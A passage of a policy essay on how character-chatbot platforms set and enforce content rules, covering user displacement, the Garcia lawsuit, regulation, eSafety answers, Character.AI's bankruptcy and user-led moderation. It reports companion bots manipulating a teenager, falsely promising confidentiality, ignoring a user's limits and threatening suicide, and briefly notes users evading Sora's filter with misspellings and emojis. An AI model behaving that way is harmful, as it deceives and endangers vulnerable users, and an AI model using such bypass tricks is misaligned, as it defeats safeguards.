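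A ticked box was often the only age check. Rudolf Fancsiki of AICHIKI had raised his app's stated minimum age from 13 to 16, but thought stronger checks would only drive users away. He may well be right about small services that compete for people who have just refused a face scan elsewhere. Age checks on one large platform can therefore send users to services without them.

Users may also lose privacy when they move. Noé Campo built Seewa AI by himself in three weeks and could read every conversation on it, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted and private. About a third of the photos people uploaded were tagged "intimate". Luong could read his users' chats too. Someone who left Character.AI because they didn't want a company to see their face could end up exposing intimate photos and private chats to a single developer.

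These services are still small. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, and even OpenCharacter's 100,000 would be less than 1% of Character.AI's monthly users. Many more of the users who left may have gone to large uncensored sites, but nobody appears to have published a count.

A service with weaker rules doesn't necessarily do each user more harm. Luong said the average person spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter, compared with the 80 minutes that Character.AI reported in 2025. If each minute on OpenCharacter were twice as harmful, the average user would still be harmed less per day (30 × 2 = 60, compared with 80). But the top 1% spent three to four hours, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for the most vulnerable people. Someone who uses both services could also be worse off than before.

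### What happened after bans elsewhere

In 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 communities at once. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reports that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, as measured by software that detects abusive language in posts, but about 5% of users became much more toxic.

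*The Great Ban* (2024) reports that 13,963 of the core users stayed, which implies that about 2,600 left. Those who left had been the most toxic group, so Reddit would have become more pleasant even if nobody who stayed had changed. Some of the abuse may have continued on another site.

A banned community that moves to its own website can become smaller but more extreme, though this doesn't always happen. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two such communities from Reddit: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. Participation fell in both after the move. Signs of radicalisation increased in the r/The_Donald community, including among users whom the researchers could match across the two sites, so the departure of moderate members doesn't fully explain the rise. In the r/Incels community,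 the same signs often decreased.

Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, gives a reason not to measure departures by counting the users who announce them. In the 90 days before Reddit banned its FatPeopleHate community in 2015, the corresponding part of Voat, a site modelled on Reddit with looser rules, had 180 interactions. In the next 90 days it had 46,750, but the share that directly discussed moving fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because the newcomers mostly talked about other things. A keyword search for such discussion missed 87% of the real cases, and only a fifth of its matches were correct.

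People already on the receiving site may also suffer. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six Voat communities on ordinary subjects such as games and funny pictures. Toxicity in these communities doubled over several waves of Reddit bans, although few newcomers became central members. The researchers counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, so some had probably never belonged to a banned community. The number of regularly active users peaked at 11,267 just after the 2015 ban and later settled at 2,000 to 3,000. A study that stopped after one month would have greatly overestimated how many people moved for good.

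The evidence from deepfake pornography is more discouraging. MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake sexual images of real people, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images without consent. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) estimated what deepfake activity on three other sites would have been without these events. For each site, they combined other pornographic sections into a comparison whose earlier activity matched that of the deepfake section.

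On one site, the deepfake section gained an average of 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected from the comparison. On a second site, a section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, but sections for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. Requests on 4chan also rose.

Displacement probably explains only part of this growth. Over the 23 weeks of the study, 111 extra contributors a week adds up to about 2,560 people, or somewhat fewer if some returned after a break. Only 1,880 people had contributed media to MrDeepfakes in the data that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Some people who had only browsed MrDeepfakes may have started posting elsewhere, but better AI tools may also have attracted people who had never used it. The increase on the first site began in March, before either event, perhaps because users expected the law or because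 British rules were taking effect.

The percentages from these cases don't apply to character platforms. Reddit banned whole communities, whose members needed one another and had a reason to move together. A user who wants to talk to Luca doesn't need other users and can leave without them, though they may lose months of conversation. The Reddit studies also measured abuse that other people could read, whereas a companion app may harm mainly its own user. Deepfake sites serve people who want images that injure someone else, while a companion app's user may be a teenager looking for comfort after an exam.

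People who leave a platform can differ a lot from those who stay, and the platform's records can't show what happened to the people who left.

### When a stricter rule reduces harm

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100 users who each suffer one unit of harm. After it introduces a stricter rule, 60 users stay and suffer half as much. The other 40 either quit companion apps, which ends the harm, or move to a service that is three times as harmful.

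| | Most leavers quit | Most leavers move |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay, at half a unit each | 60 users, 30 units | 60 users, 30 units |
| Users who quit | 25 users, 0 units | 10 users, 0 units |
| Users who move, at three units each | 15 users, 45 units | 30 users, 90 units |
| Total harm, compared with 100 before | 75 | 120 |

The rule reduces total harm by a quarter in the first case and increases it by a fifth in the second. In both cases, the platform's own records show 60 remaining users and a fall in harm on its service from 100 units to 30. The company could therefore truthfully report a 70% improvement while its former users were worse off overall.

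The general formula is

total harm = S × a + M × b

where S is the number who stay, a is the harm to each of them, M is the number who move and b is the harm to each of those. With the figures above, the total is 30 + 3M, so the rule reduces harm as long as no more than 23 of the 40 leavers move. If 15 people move, the other service would have to be more than about 4.7 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. If 30 move, 2.4 times would be enough.

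The example assumes that everyone starts with the same amount of harm, which is unlikely. Suppose the 15 people who move in the first case were heavy users who began with two units each. Total harm before the rule would be 115 units. Afterwards these 15 would suffer six units each, or 90 in all, and the total would rise to 120. The rule would then do slightly more harm than good, even though the same number of people move.

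New users could change the result in the other direction. Ahmed cites a study which found that Reddit's quarantines, which restricted communities without removing them, barely changed existing members' behaviour but greatly reduced recruitment. In the second case above, the rule adds 20 units of harm. If 40 new users later join and each suffers half a unit instead of one, the 20 units saved would offset that. This works only if they would have joined under the old rule and don't go to the harsher service instead.

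The calculation also counts quitting as a pure gain. Someone who used a character to practise difficult conversations loses that practice when they leave, and a sudden loss can cause grief, as it did among Replika users. A full account would subtract these lost benefits, which would be harder to measure than the harm.

Displacement is a better argument against some rules than others. If a ban on captivity scenes drives adults to a site with no crisis notices, the company should consider allowing Luca's plot under a label. It shouldn't keep sexualised child characters on the same grounds, even if their users will go to Chub AI. Hosting them would make that material easier for new people to find and would show users that the platform considers it acceptable. The company is also responsible for what its own model writes, whatever another site would have produced.

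To find out which case applies, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after a rule changes. One platform can see that an account has become inactive, and another can see that a new account has opened, but neither can tell that both belong to the same person. Volunteers could share how long they spend on each app, from well before the change until at least several months after it. Asking them regularly about sleep, distress and unwanted sexual content would help researchers estimate the harm to people who stay, quit or move. Researchers could also run the same test conversations on both services to compare what their characters say.

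The study would need a comparison group too, because people leave apps for many reasons. If the rule isn't urgent, the company could apply it to a random half of its adult users first and compare how many in each half quit or move to another app. It should also contact a random sample of people who leave, since those who explain themselves on Reddit may not be typical. Teenagers would need extra safeguards, and independent researchers would be a better choice than the company to question them.

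A complete shutdown would remove uncertainty about how many users stay, because none could. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid, though it has since named a winning bidder. If the platform did close, and each user had suffered the same amount of harm there, total harm would fall only if fewer than a third of them moved to services three times as harmful.

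## Meeting the demands of regulators, courts and rights holders

A character platform can't safely ignore judges, regulators or rights holders such as Disney, though it can ignore a petition with 2,000 signatures. They usually pursue the company rather than a character's creator, because the company is easy to find and the creator may be a teenager using a pseudonym in another country. The company therefore has good reason to impose one set of rules that satisfies whoever can hurt it most, even when creators and users would accept looser ones.

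### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI; its two founders; and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. As Jones recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), Garcia alleged that the company used a manipulative, humanlike chatbot to draw Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship and that it reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

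The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the characters said. It also cited earlier cases in which courts had refused to hold the makers of music and games liable for suicides.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She also ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a defective product in claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not in claims about the content of the conversations.

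Under this distinction, a parent could not sue on the grounds that Luca Ferrante, the mafia boss, is a defective product because he is jealous. The parent could still argue that the app was defective because it let a 14-year-old reach him. The ruling therefore directs lawsuits towards age checks, filters and reporting tools, which only the company can provide.

Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and no trial tested them. Harrison Dupré reports that in 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide. Garcia's was one of them, and Jones dates its dismissal to October. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

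### Who answers for a character that a user wrote

Another user had created Setzer's best-known companion, which was based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. A company might therefore say that it only hosted someone else's character. In American law, that defence usually rests on Section 230, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Character Technologies didn't raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Conway didn't rule on it.

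The defence is partly convincing, because the model continues a story that a creator and a user set up. If the company were held responsible for every line that 18 million characters might produce, it would probably ban whole genres, removing harmless dark fiction along with the dangerous replies.

However, the company chose and trained the model that wrote the sentence, and only the company could have checked it before the user saw it. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a provider of it, so the company could be one of several providers of a single reply.

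A 2008 case about a website for finding flatmates suggests where a court might draw the line. A federal appeals court held that Roommates.com could lose its protection for discriminatory profiles because it made users answer questions on subjects such as their sex and sexual orientation. It kept its protection for what people wrote in an open comment box. Luca's greeting resembles what people wrote in that box. But when a model turns a request for comfort into a sexual advance that nobody asked for, the company has contributed much more than a place for users to write.

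It would be reasonable to treat the creator's text as user content until the company learns that it breaks the law, and to hold the company responsible for replies its own model generates. Some cases would remain difficult, such as when a creator writes that a character urges people to starve themselves and the model follows the instruction. The creator asked for the harm, but the company could have trained its model to refuse.

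Companies sometimes fear that moderating content will make them look responsible for it. A New York court reasoned this way in a 1995 ruling against the online service Prodigy, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this disincentive to moderate. Garcia's theory creates an incentive to moderate, because the alleged defect is a missing safeguard.

Kentucky's lawsuit depends less on who wrote the character. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in January 2026, begins a civil enforcement action against Character.AI and both founders. According to Jones, the state alleges that the company failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. If these allegations are true, it hardly matters who created the character, because the company collected the child's words either way.

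### What American laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, places its duties on the "operator" that makes a companion chatbot available, regardless of who wrote the character. A chatbot can fall under the law if it gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law probably covers Tobias Wren, the ship's surgeon, if a user returns to him every evening, even though his creator wanted an adventure story.

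As enacted, the law requires an operator to publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The operator must tell people they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably believe otherwise. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

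The suicide clause could affect a lot of fiction. A cautious operator might stop Wren from discussing a sailor's wish to die, even in a careful story. The protections for minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, so a company could avoid them by not finding out. Lawsuits like Garcia's are therefore an important addition, because a court can treat the missing age check as a fault.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers adults as well. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to help and remind them every three hours during long conversations that they are not talking to a person. Character.AI's average user spends about two hours a day on the service, so these reminders would mostly reach the heaviest users.

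In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, to explain how they develop and approve characters, monitor harm and enforce their age limits. The following month, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, though the timing doesn't show that the bill caused the decision.

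### Britain, Australia and China

In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, explained that the act covers services where users can create chatbots and make them available to others. The text those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. Calling Luca's replies user content could help the company escape liability in the United States, but in Britain it makes the company responsible for assessing and managing their risks.

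The Act requires these services to remove illegal content when they become aware of it and to protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Its main category of pornography excludes content that is only text, so a written sex scene with Luca doesn't trigger the same age-check duty as a pornographic picture of him. Australia's definition is broader, and its online safety regulator, eSafety, includes "high-impact text-based sexual content" in it. A platform that wants one rule for both countries would have to follow the Australian one.

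The British approach left a gap for chatbots that companies make themselves and users can't share. In February 2026, the government announced it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

Australia's final codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. They require age checks on the features most likely to produce material unsuitable for children. Medium-risk services without such checks must provide extra protection. Platforms must also offer ways to report problems and get help, moderate consistently and test their systems.

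China regulates the relationship more directly. Draft rules published in December 2025 included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required a person to take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, bar services from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. A platform with user-created characters would therefore have to judge whether each one amounts to a partner. ByteDance and Alibaba shut down their user-created characters instead.

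| Place | Main duties of the platform | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a suicide protocol, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help, repeat the AI notice | Up to $15,000 a day |
| United Kingdom | Assess risks, remove illegal content, protect children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
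| Australia | Check ages for the riskiest features, moderate, test and report | Up to A$49.5 million per breach |
| China | Disclose that the service is AI, offer minors no virtual partners or relatives | Suspension of the service |

None of these duties falls on the creator. A large platform can write separate versions of its rules for each country, but every version adds work and possible mistakes. Small services can instead block a country or hope that its regulator doesn't notice them.

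### What four companies told eSafety

The most detailed information about moderation inside these companies comes from Australia. On 16 October 2025, eSafety gave formal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they had protected children between July and September. It asked about age checks, enforcement, staffing, training data, safety testing and the filtering of messages and replies.

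Its separate survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 found that 8% had used an AI companion, equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally. About 5% had used Character.AI, compared with 1% for Chai and less than 0.5% each for Chub AI and Nomi.

| Answer to eSafety | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | No models | Half its models |
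| Checked replies for child sexual exploitation | All relevant models | All relevant models it hosted | No models | Half its models |
| Confirmed user reports of child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed user reports of self-harm content | 642 | 28 | No rule against it | 2 |

Nomi told eSafety that its seven employees spent some time on safety, though none was dedicated to it. Nomi doesn't let users share the characters they make, so it has no public gallery to moderate. Chub AI has a public gallery, which makes its lack of dedicated staff harder to defend.

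Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. It had about 20 million monthly users at the time, or 1.25 million per moderator. Confirmed reports alone would have given the moderators little work. Adding 3,164 reports of pornography to those in the table gives 5,333 over three months, or about 58 a day, which is fewer than four per moderator. Mistaken reports would have added work, but the low total also suggests that users reported very little of what characters said.

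Chub AI's 47 reports all concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", people or organisations with recognised expertise, so none of the confirmed reports came from an ordinary user. Graphika had found thousands of sexualised characters there who appeared to be minors, so the low number of reports doesn't mean there was little to report.

Chub AI used a list of forbidden words to filter users' messages for new child abuse material, but only on 56% of its models. It didn't check the models' replies, and instead chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. This is weak protection on a platform where users write the characters, because a character's definition can change how the same model behaves.

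The answers also help explain why Character.AI's crisis pop-up failed when reporters tested it. For adults, the company compared messages with a list of terms about suicide and self-harm, but a person can easily describe despair without using a listed term. Only the under-18 version added a classifier to check the character's replies.

None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, which classifies the mood of a text. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it classified the user's intent instead. The objection is sound, but the companies offered little evidence that their alternatives worked. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Chai gave its error rates only as high, medium or low. Without measured error rates, an operator can't judge whether a stricter filter is worthwhile.

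Chai's answers also conflict with eSafety's finding that Chai, among other services, didn't direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Chai said a replacement model offered "resources and de-escalation". It was still introducing its redirection system, so it may have been describing a feature many users didn't have yet. eSafety didn't test any of the companies' claims.

The questions seem to have led to some changes. Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia, and Character.AI ended chat for Australian minors in early 2026, some weeks after the announced date of its ban. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, before the formal notice arrived, but the block did not change any of the characters on its service. It had earlier restricted some characters in Australia, but its message to users advised them to use a VPN, which hides their location.

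### Disney's demand

In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over the unauthorised use of Disney characters, as Knapp reports in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). Character.AI removed characters in response.

Rights holders could object to more characters on Character.AI than any of the safety rules discussed so far would remove. In Kieserman and colleagues' random sample, characters from existing fandoms were nearly five times as common as those involving violence or abuse. Disney holds the rights to only some of those fandom characters, but other studios could make the same demand. A platform that removed every unlicensed character would lose many that nobody considers dangerous.

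Fans can argue that unauthorised stories usually don't harm sales, and that parody and criticism deserve protection. These arguments are stronger for a free story than for a platform that sells subscriptions and advertising around the characters. A Disney princess who flirts with a child could also damage Disney's brand, even if the company had no part in writing her.

American copyright law offers hosting services some protection if they promptly remove infringing material after a complaint. This protection fits a character's picture and definition fairly well, but whether it covers new dialogue that the company's own model writes in the character's voice is less clear. A platform has little reason to test the question against Disney when it can delete the character in a few seconds, even if doing so interrupts users' stories.

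### App stores, payment firms and model makers

A platform's business partners can act without going to court. An app store can reject an update or remove the app, which is probably why Storychat's apps are stricter than its website. App stores can also take over some age checks. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter checks for downloading 18+ apps in Australia. During the period eSafety examined, Apple's age checks applied only when parents had turned on parental controls.

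Payment firms have similar leverage over websites. Civitai, where users share AI image models, tightened its rules in 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still stopped serving it that May because of explicit AI-generated content. A character platform that depends on subscriptions could face the same demand. The affected users would have no say in the decision and might get no explanation, because the processor's customer is the platform.

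Model makers can also cut off access to their models, which gave OpenAI leverage when it demanded that AI Dungeon act immediately against sexual stories about children. A platform can reduce this leverage by using open-weight models, but they can't replace an app store or a card network, so the platform may still have to follow those companies' rules.

Some of these demands are clearly justified, including the one OpenAI made. But partners can push a platform to ban lawful fiction only because it might embarrass them. A platform could at least publish which of its rules outside parties demanded, so users know whom to challenge.

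### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

The costs of running the service were probably enough on their own to bankrupt Character.ai. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports from the filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny, relaying more of Koebler's reporting, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff between January and August 2026. Computing alone averaged about $7 million a month and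 staff another $2.5 million, while total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

The company had tried to save money by cutting jobs, using cheaper hardware and switching to open-weight models. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. By August it was still losing $8–9 million a month, and many employees had left because they doubted it would survive.

These figures support the conclusion that legal and regulatory costs added to the losses of a business that already spent far more than it earned. They don't show that moderation, or a lack of it, caused the failure. Stricter rules may have driven away paying users, and weaker ones may have led to lawsuits, but the reported filings measure neither effect.

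### The auction

Disney was involved with Character.AI before the bankruptcy began. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to a transitional services agreement between the two companies dated 18 September 2026. That month, Disney hired Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's former chief executive, as its chief technology officer. It then offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The licence would let Disney use Character.AI's property, but it wouldn't bring Disney's characters back to the platform.

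On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform itself. Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that the bidder had existed for one day. It offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some liabilities and would receive $350,000 if another bidder won. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret for commercial reasons. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company identify the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

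Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence and some of Character.AI's legal claims for $20 million. Together, the two bids come to about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023. The cash for the platform would cover only about three months of losses at the August rate, so the new owner will have to cut costs or raise revenue quickly.

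Under the proposed terms, the buyer would take the assets free of most old claims. People with unsettled claims against Character.AI would generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company or from other defendants. This makes a sale possible, since few investors would take on an unknown number of lawsuits, but it also lets the characters continue under a new owner while much of the liability for past harm stays with the bankrupt company.

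### The fight over private chats

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to sell Character.AI users' data. Giella lists Kentucky among them. The data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, linked to profiles and internet addresses. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A system meant to find people who were dangerous or in distress therefore produced sensitive records that a buyer could acquire.

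The states argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. They also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. If the court agrees, the next owner could have to follow safety rules before it starts running the platform.

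*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opening deal needed a court order allowing the chats to move without asking users for consent again. The practical argument for moving them is that users want to keep their stories, and if everyone had to opt in, people who missed the email could lose years of conversation. The company says it isn't selling information to a data broker and that chats will move only so users can keep their accounts and characters.

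A buyer can keep a companion app's characters running without unlimited rights to users' chats. A court could let the buyer store the chats and use them to run the service, but ban resale and require consent for any new purpose. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company reminded people that they could export their data or delete their accounts. But users who delete their accounts to protect their privacy also lose the characters they wanted to keep.

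The company now says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs, and the states had asked for at least that. Their objection also covered chats that users wrote as minors, and those users may outnumber the ones who are under 18 now. Someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 could be 18 now, and the company didn't explain in its announcement how it will treat those conversations. The exclusion could also miss a child who registered as an adult.

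Some characters promised more privacy than the company did. Jones describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said it would keep everything "just between you and me", even though the company stores the chat. A rule against false promises of confidentiality would be easier to justify than a ban on every fictional therapist.

Removing the chats may not remove their influence on the models. Character.AI trains its models on conversations, and eSafety found that Chai and Nomi did too. Jones wants the judge to pause the sale until investigators establish how the company built its models. The states cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including one involving Kurbo, a weight-loss service that collected information from children under 13.

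If someone proves a serious violation, destroying the models would be an equally serious remedy. It would also change the voice of every character that depends on them, including those of adults whose data the company obtained lawfully. A pause would also be costly, because the company is losing money every month. Still, a short independent review of the training records seems reasonable before a court transfers data that nobody can reliably take back.

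The US Trustee, the government office that oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November to advise the court on users' interests. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves them, the company expects to complete them around 31 December, and a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs doesn't.

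## Dividing authority among platform, creators, users and communities

Character.AI's next owner will be able to change the rules for every character without consulting the people who write or talk to those characters. A platform could let adults set some limits for themselves, share moderation with creators and volunteers, and allow people to challenge its decisions. Some services already do parts of this. However, much of the evidence on these approaches comes from social media, where a volunteer can read the whole forum, while most of what matters on a character platform happens in private chats.

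### Filters that adults set for themselves

Adults can set their own filters to hide characters from the listings or change what characters say. JanitorAI has a page where users can filter its listings by blocking creators, characters, tags and keywords. FictionLab, an AI storytelling service, lets users hide or blur mature scenarios.

These filters only check the text that describes a character. According to JanitorAI's *FAQ*, blocking the word "pink" hides any character whose tags or public biography contain it, including a man who wears a pink shirt. But a user who blocks "kidnapping" will still see the mafia boss Luca Ferrante if his creator never used the word. The filters also apply to a user's own characters. JanitorAI's *My account was banned* tells creators that a character marked "blocked" may contain a word they blocked themselves.

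By default, the model in JanitorAI's phone app gives mild replies and the app blocks some explicit words, but users can turn this off in their settings on the website. Character.AI lets users mute words they don't want characters to use, according to the phone company Vodafone.

Some users want this kind of control. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) covers about 22,400 posts about Character.AI. In 10.5% of them, users wanted to manage boundaries, either on the content of a conversation or on their personal information. In 23%, users wanted characters to keep track of the context. The two wishes are related, because a character who forgets that he is playing the user's father can't respect a limit that depends on that role.

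Muting words doesn't stop unwanted advances that contain no explicit language. Asking the character to stop may not work either. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman told her companion that she disliked how he turned every subject to sex. They argued, but he kept doing it. Users' settings therefore need to be enforced outside the character. The operator's software could check each reply against the user's settings and have the model replace any reply that breaks them.

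Software can also alter content instead of hiding it. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes DIY-MOD, a browser extension that does this for social media posts. It asks follow-up questions, such as whether a sensitivity to jewellery covers every type, and how distressing the user finds it. Filters can last a day, a week or indefinitely. Users can export their filters, so a member of an eating disorder support group could share theirs with others.

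This would be harder in a story. If the software softens Luca's threat on the screen but sends the original to the model with the next message, his next reply may refer to a threat the user never saw. To prevent this, the operator would have to send the model the softened version instead.

Personal filters work worst when the user's judgment is impaired. Someone who limits a character's self-harm themes in the afternoon may remove the limit at 3 a.m., when they need it most. A platform could apply stricter settings immediately but wait a day before loosening them. This delay seems a sensible default for a few sensitive themes, though it would irritate users who only want to allow swearing.

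### Tags and the duties of creators

On the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, authors choose from a short list of major warnings or state that they have chosen not to warn, and can then add their own tags. Volunteers link tags that mean the same thing, so a reader who excludes one wording also excludes the others. The site can host very dark fiction because readers have a good idea of what they are opening.

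JanitorAI's system is similar, but its main label for dark material, the "Dead Dove" tag, is broad. Creators must use it for torture and cannibalism, but also for non-graphic violence, sexism and any specific crime, so a detective character who chases a jewel thief could carry the same tag as a torturer. The specific warnings that go with the tag are more useful, and creators may not hide or censor them. Some themes, such as infidelity, need a warning but not the tag.

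An author on Archive of Our Own can finish a story before tagging it, but Luca's creator has to tag him before anyone has talked to him, and the model may later add themes that nobody chose. A tag may also fit only part of a chatbot. Kieserman and colleagues found that many creators put several characters into one chatbot, such as a family or a classroom.

JanitorAI enforces creators' duties with penalties. It may remove a character without warning, restrict the creator's account or close it permanently. Its milder practice of correcting missing tags is proportionate, since creators often omit them through carelessness.

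A case in Chen and Hiniker's study shows how far a creator's duty can reasonably extend. A woman began a romance on Character.AI with a character based on a mentally ill man from a book she hadn't read. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her, told her not to wear a dress to a party, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to leave him. She said this frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship.

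A warning about the character's illness and possessiveness would have told the user what she was choosing. The creator was best placed to write it, because only the creator was sure to know the book the character came from. The suicide threat may have come from the model alone, and the platform should be responsible for it.

### Volunteers and juries

JanitorAI has also relied on volunteer moderators. In 2023, Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* described a student who helped other users set up the service and later became a moderator at the company's request. People like her know the genres and slang, and may recognise a coded tag that a new employee would miss.

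The best evidence for volunteer moderation comes from social media. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites estimates that AI produces about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, but as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert, who studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum for history questions, gives volunteers part of the credit for the difference. The comparison can't show how much they contribute, because the sites differ in many other ways. These volunteers also moderate posts that everyone can see.

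On a character platform, volunteers could correct tags, review the text of reported characters and answer questions about the rules. They shouldn't read private chats unless a user chooses to share one. AI Dungeon's players objected strongly when staff read their stories, and volunteers would be harder to supervise than staff.

Volunteers may also get too much work. JanitorAI has 2.5 million daily users, according to Forbes. If one in 10,000 users reported a character each day, and each report took five minutes, moderators would have about 21 hours of work a day. Some of it would involve reading descriptions of child abuse. A company that earns money from the service should pay people to do that.

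Other users enforce norms without any official role. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* analyses 254 comments on 41 videos made with OpenAI's Sora. Some commenters told other users not to misuse real people's images, while some shared ways to get forbidden requests past the filter, including misspellings, emojis and foreign languages. Public comments can discourage a disrespectful video, but not a cruel character that only one person talks to.

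A user jury gives users a formal vote in moderation decisions. The online game *League of Legends* tried this in the early 2010s, when players read chat logs from reported matches and voted to punish or pardon the reported player. Others in the match had already seen the chat, so the jury exposed less private conversation than it would on a character platform.

Juries can be more accurate than their members, but only if the members are usually right. Suppose five jurors vote independently on whether a character breaks a rule. The majority is right about 84% of the time if each juror is right 70% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Fans of dark romance may be good judges of whether Luca has the right tags, but poor judges of whether he should be available at all, since they already like characters like him.

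Consultation is less demanding, because the company asks users for their views but still makes the decision. It could ask a random sample of adult users about a planned rule, then publish the results and the reasons for its decision. An open forum thread is cheaper but mostly attracts people with strong feelings. With either method, a company can easily consult users after it has already made up its mind.

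### Appeals with reasons

An appeal lets someone challenge a decision and, ideally, have a different person review it. Under Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, people can appeal every moderation decision on the servers that the social network's own team moderates. Roblox, where users create games for one another, gives them 30 days to appeal, or six months in the European Union, where they can also take a dispute to a certified outside body.

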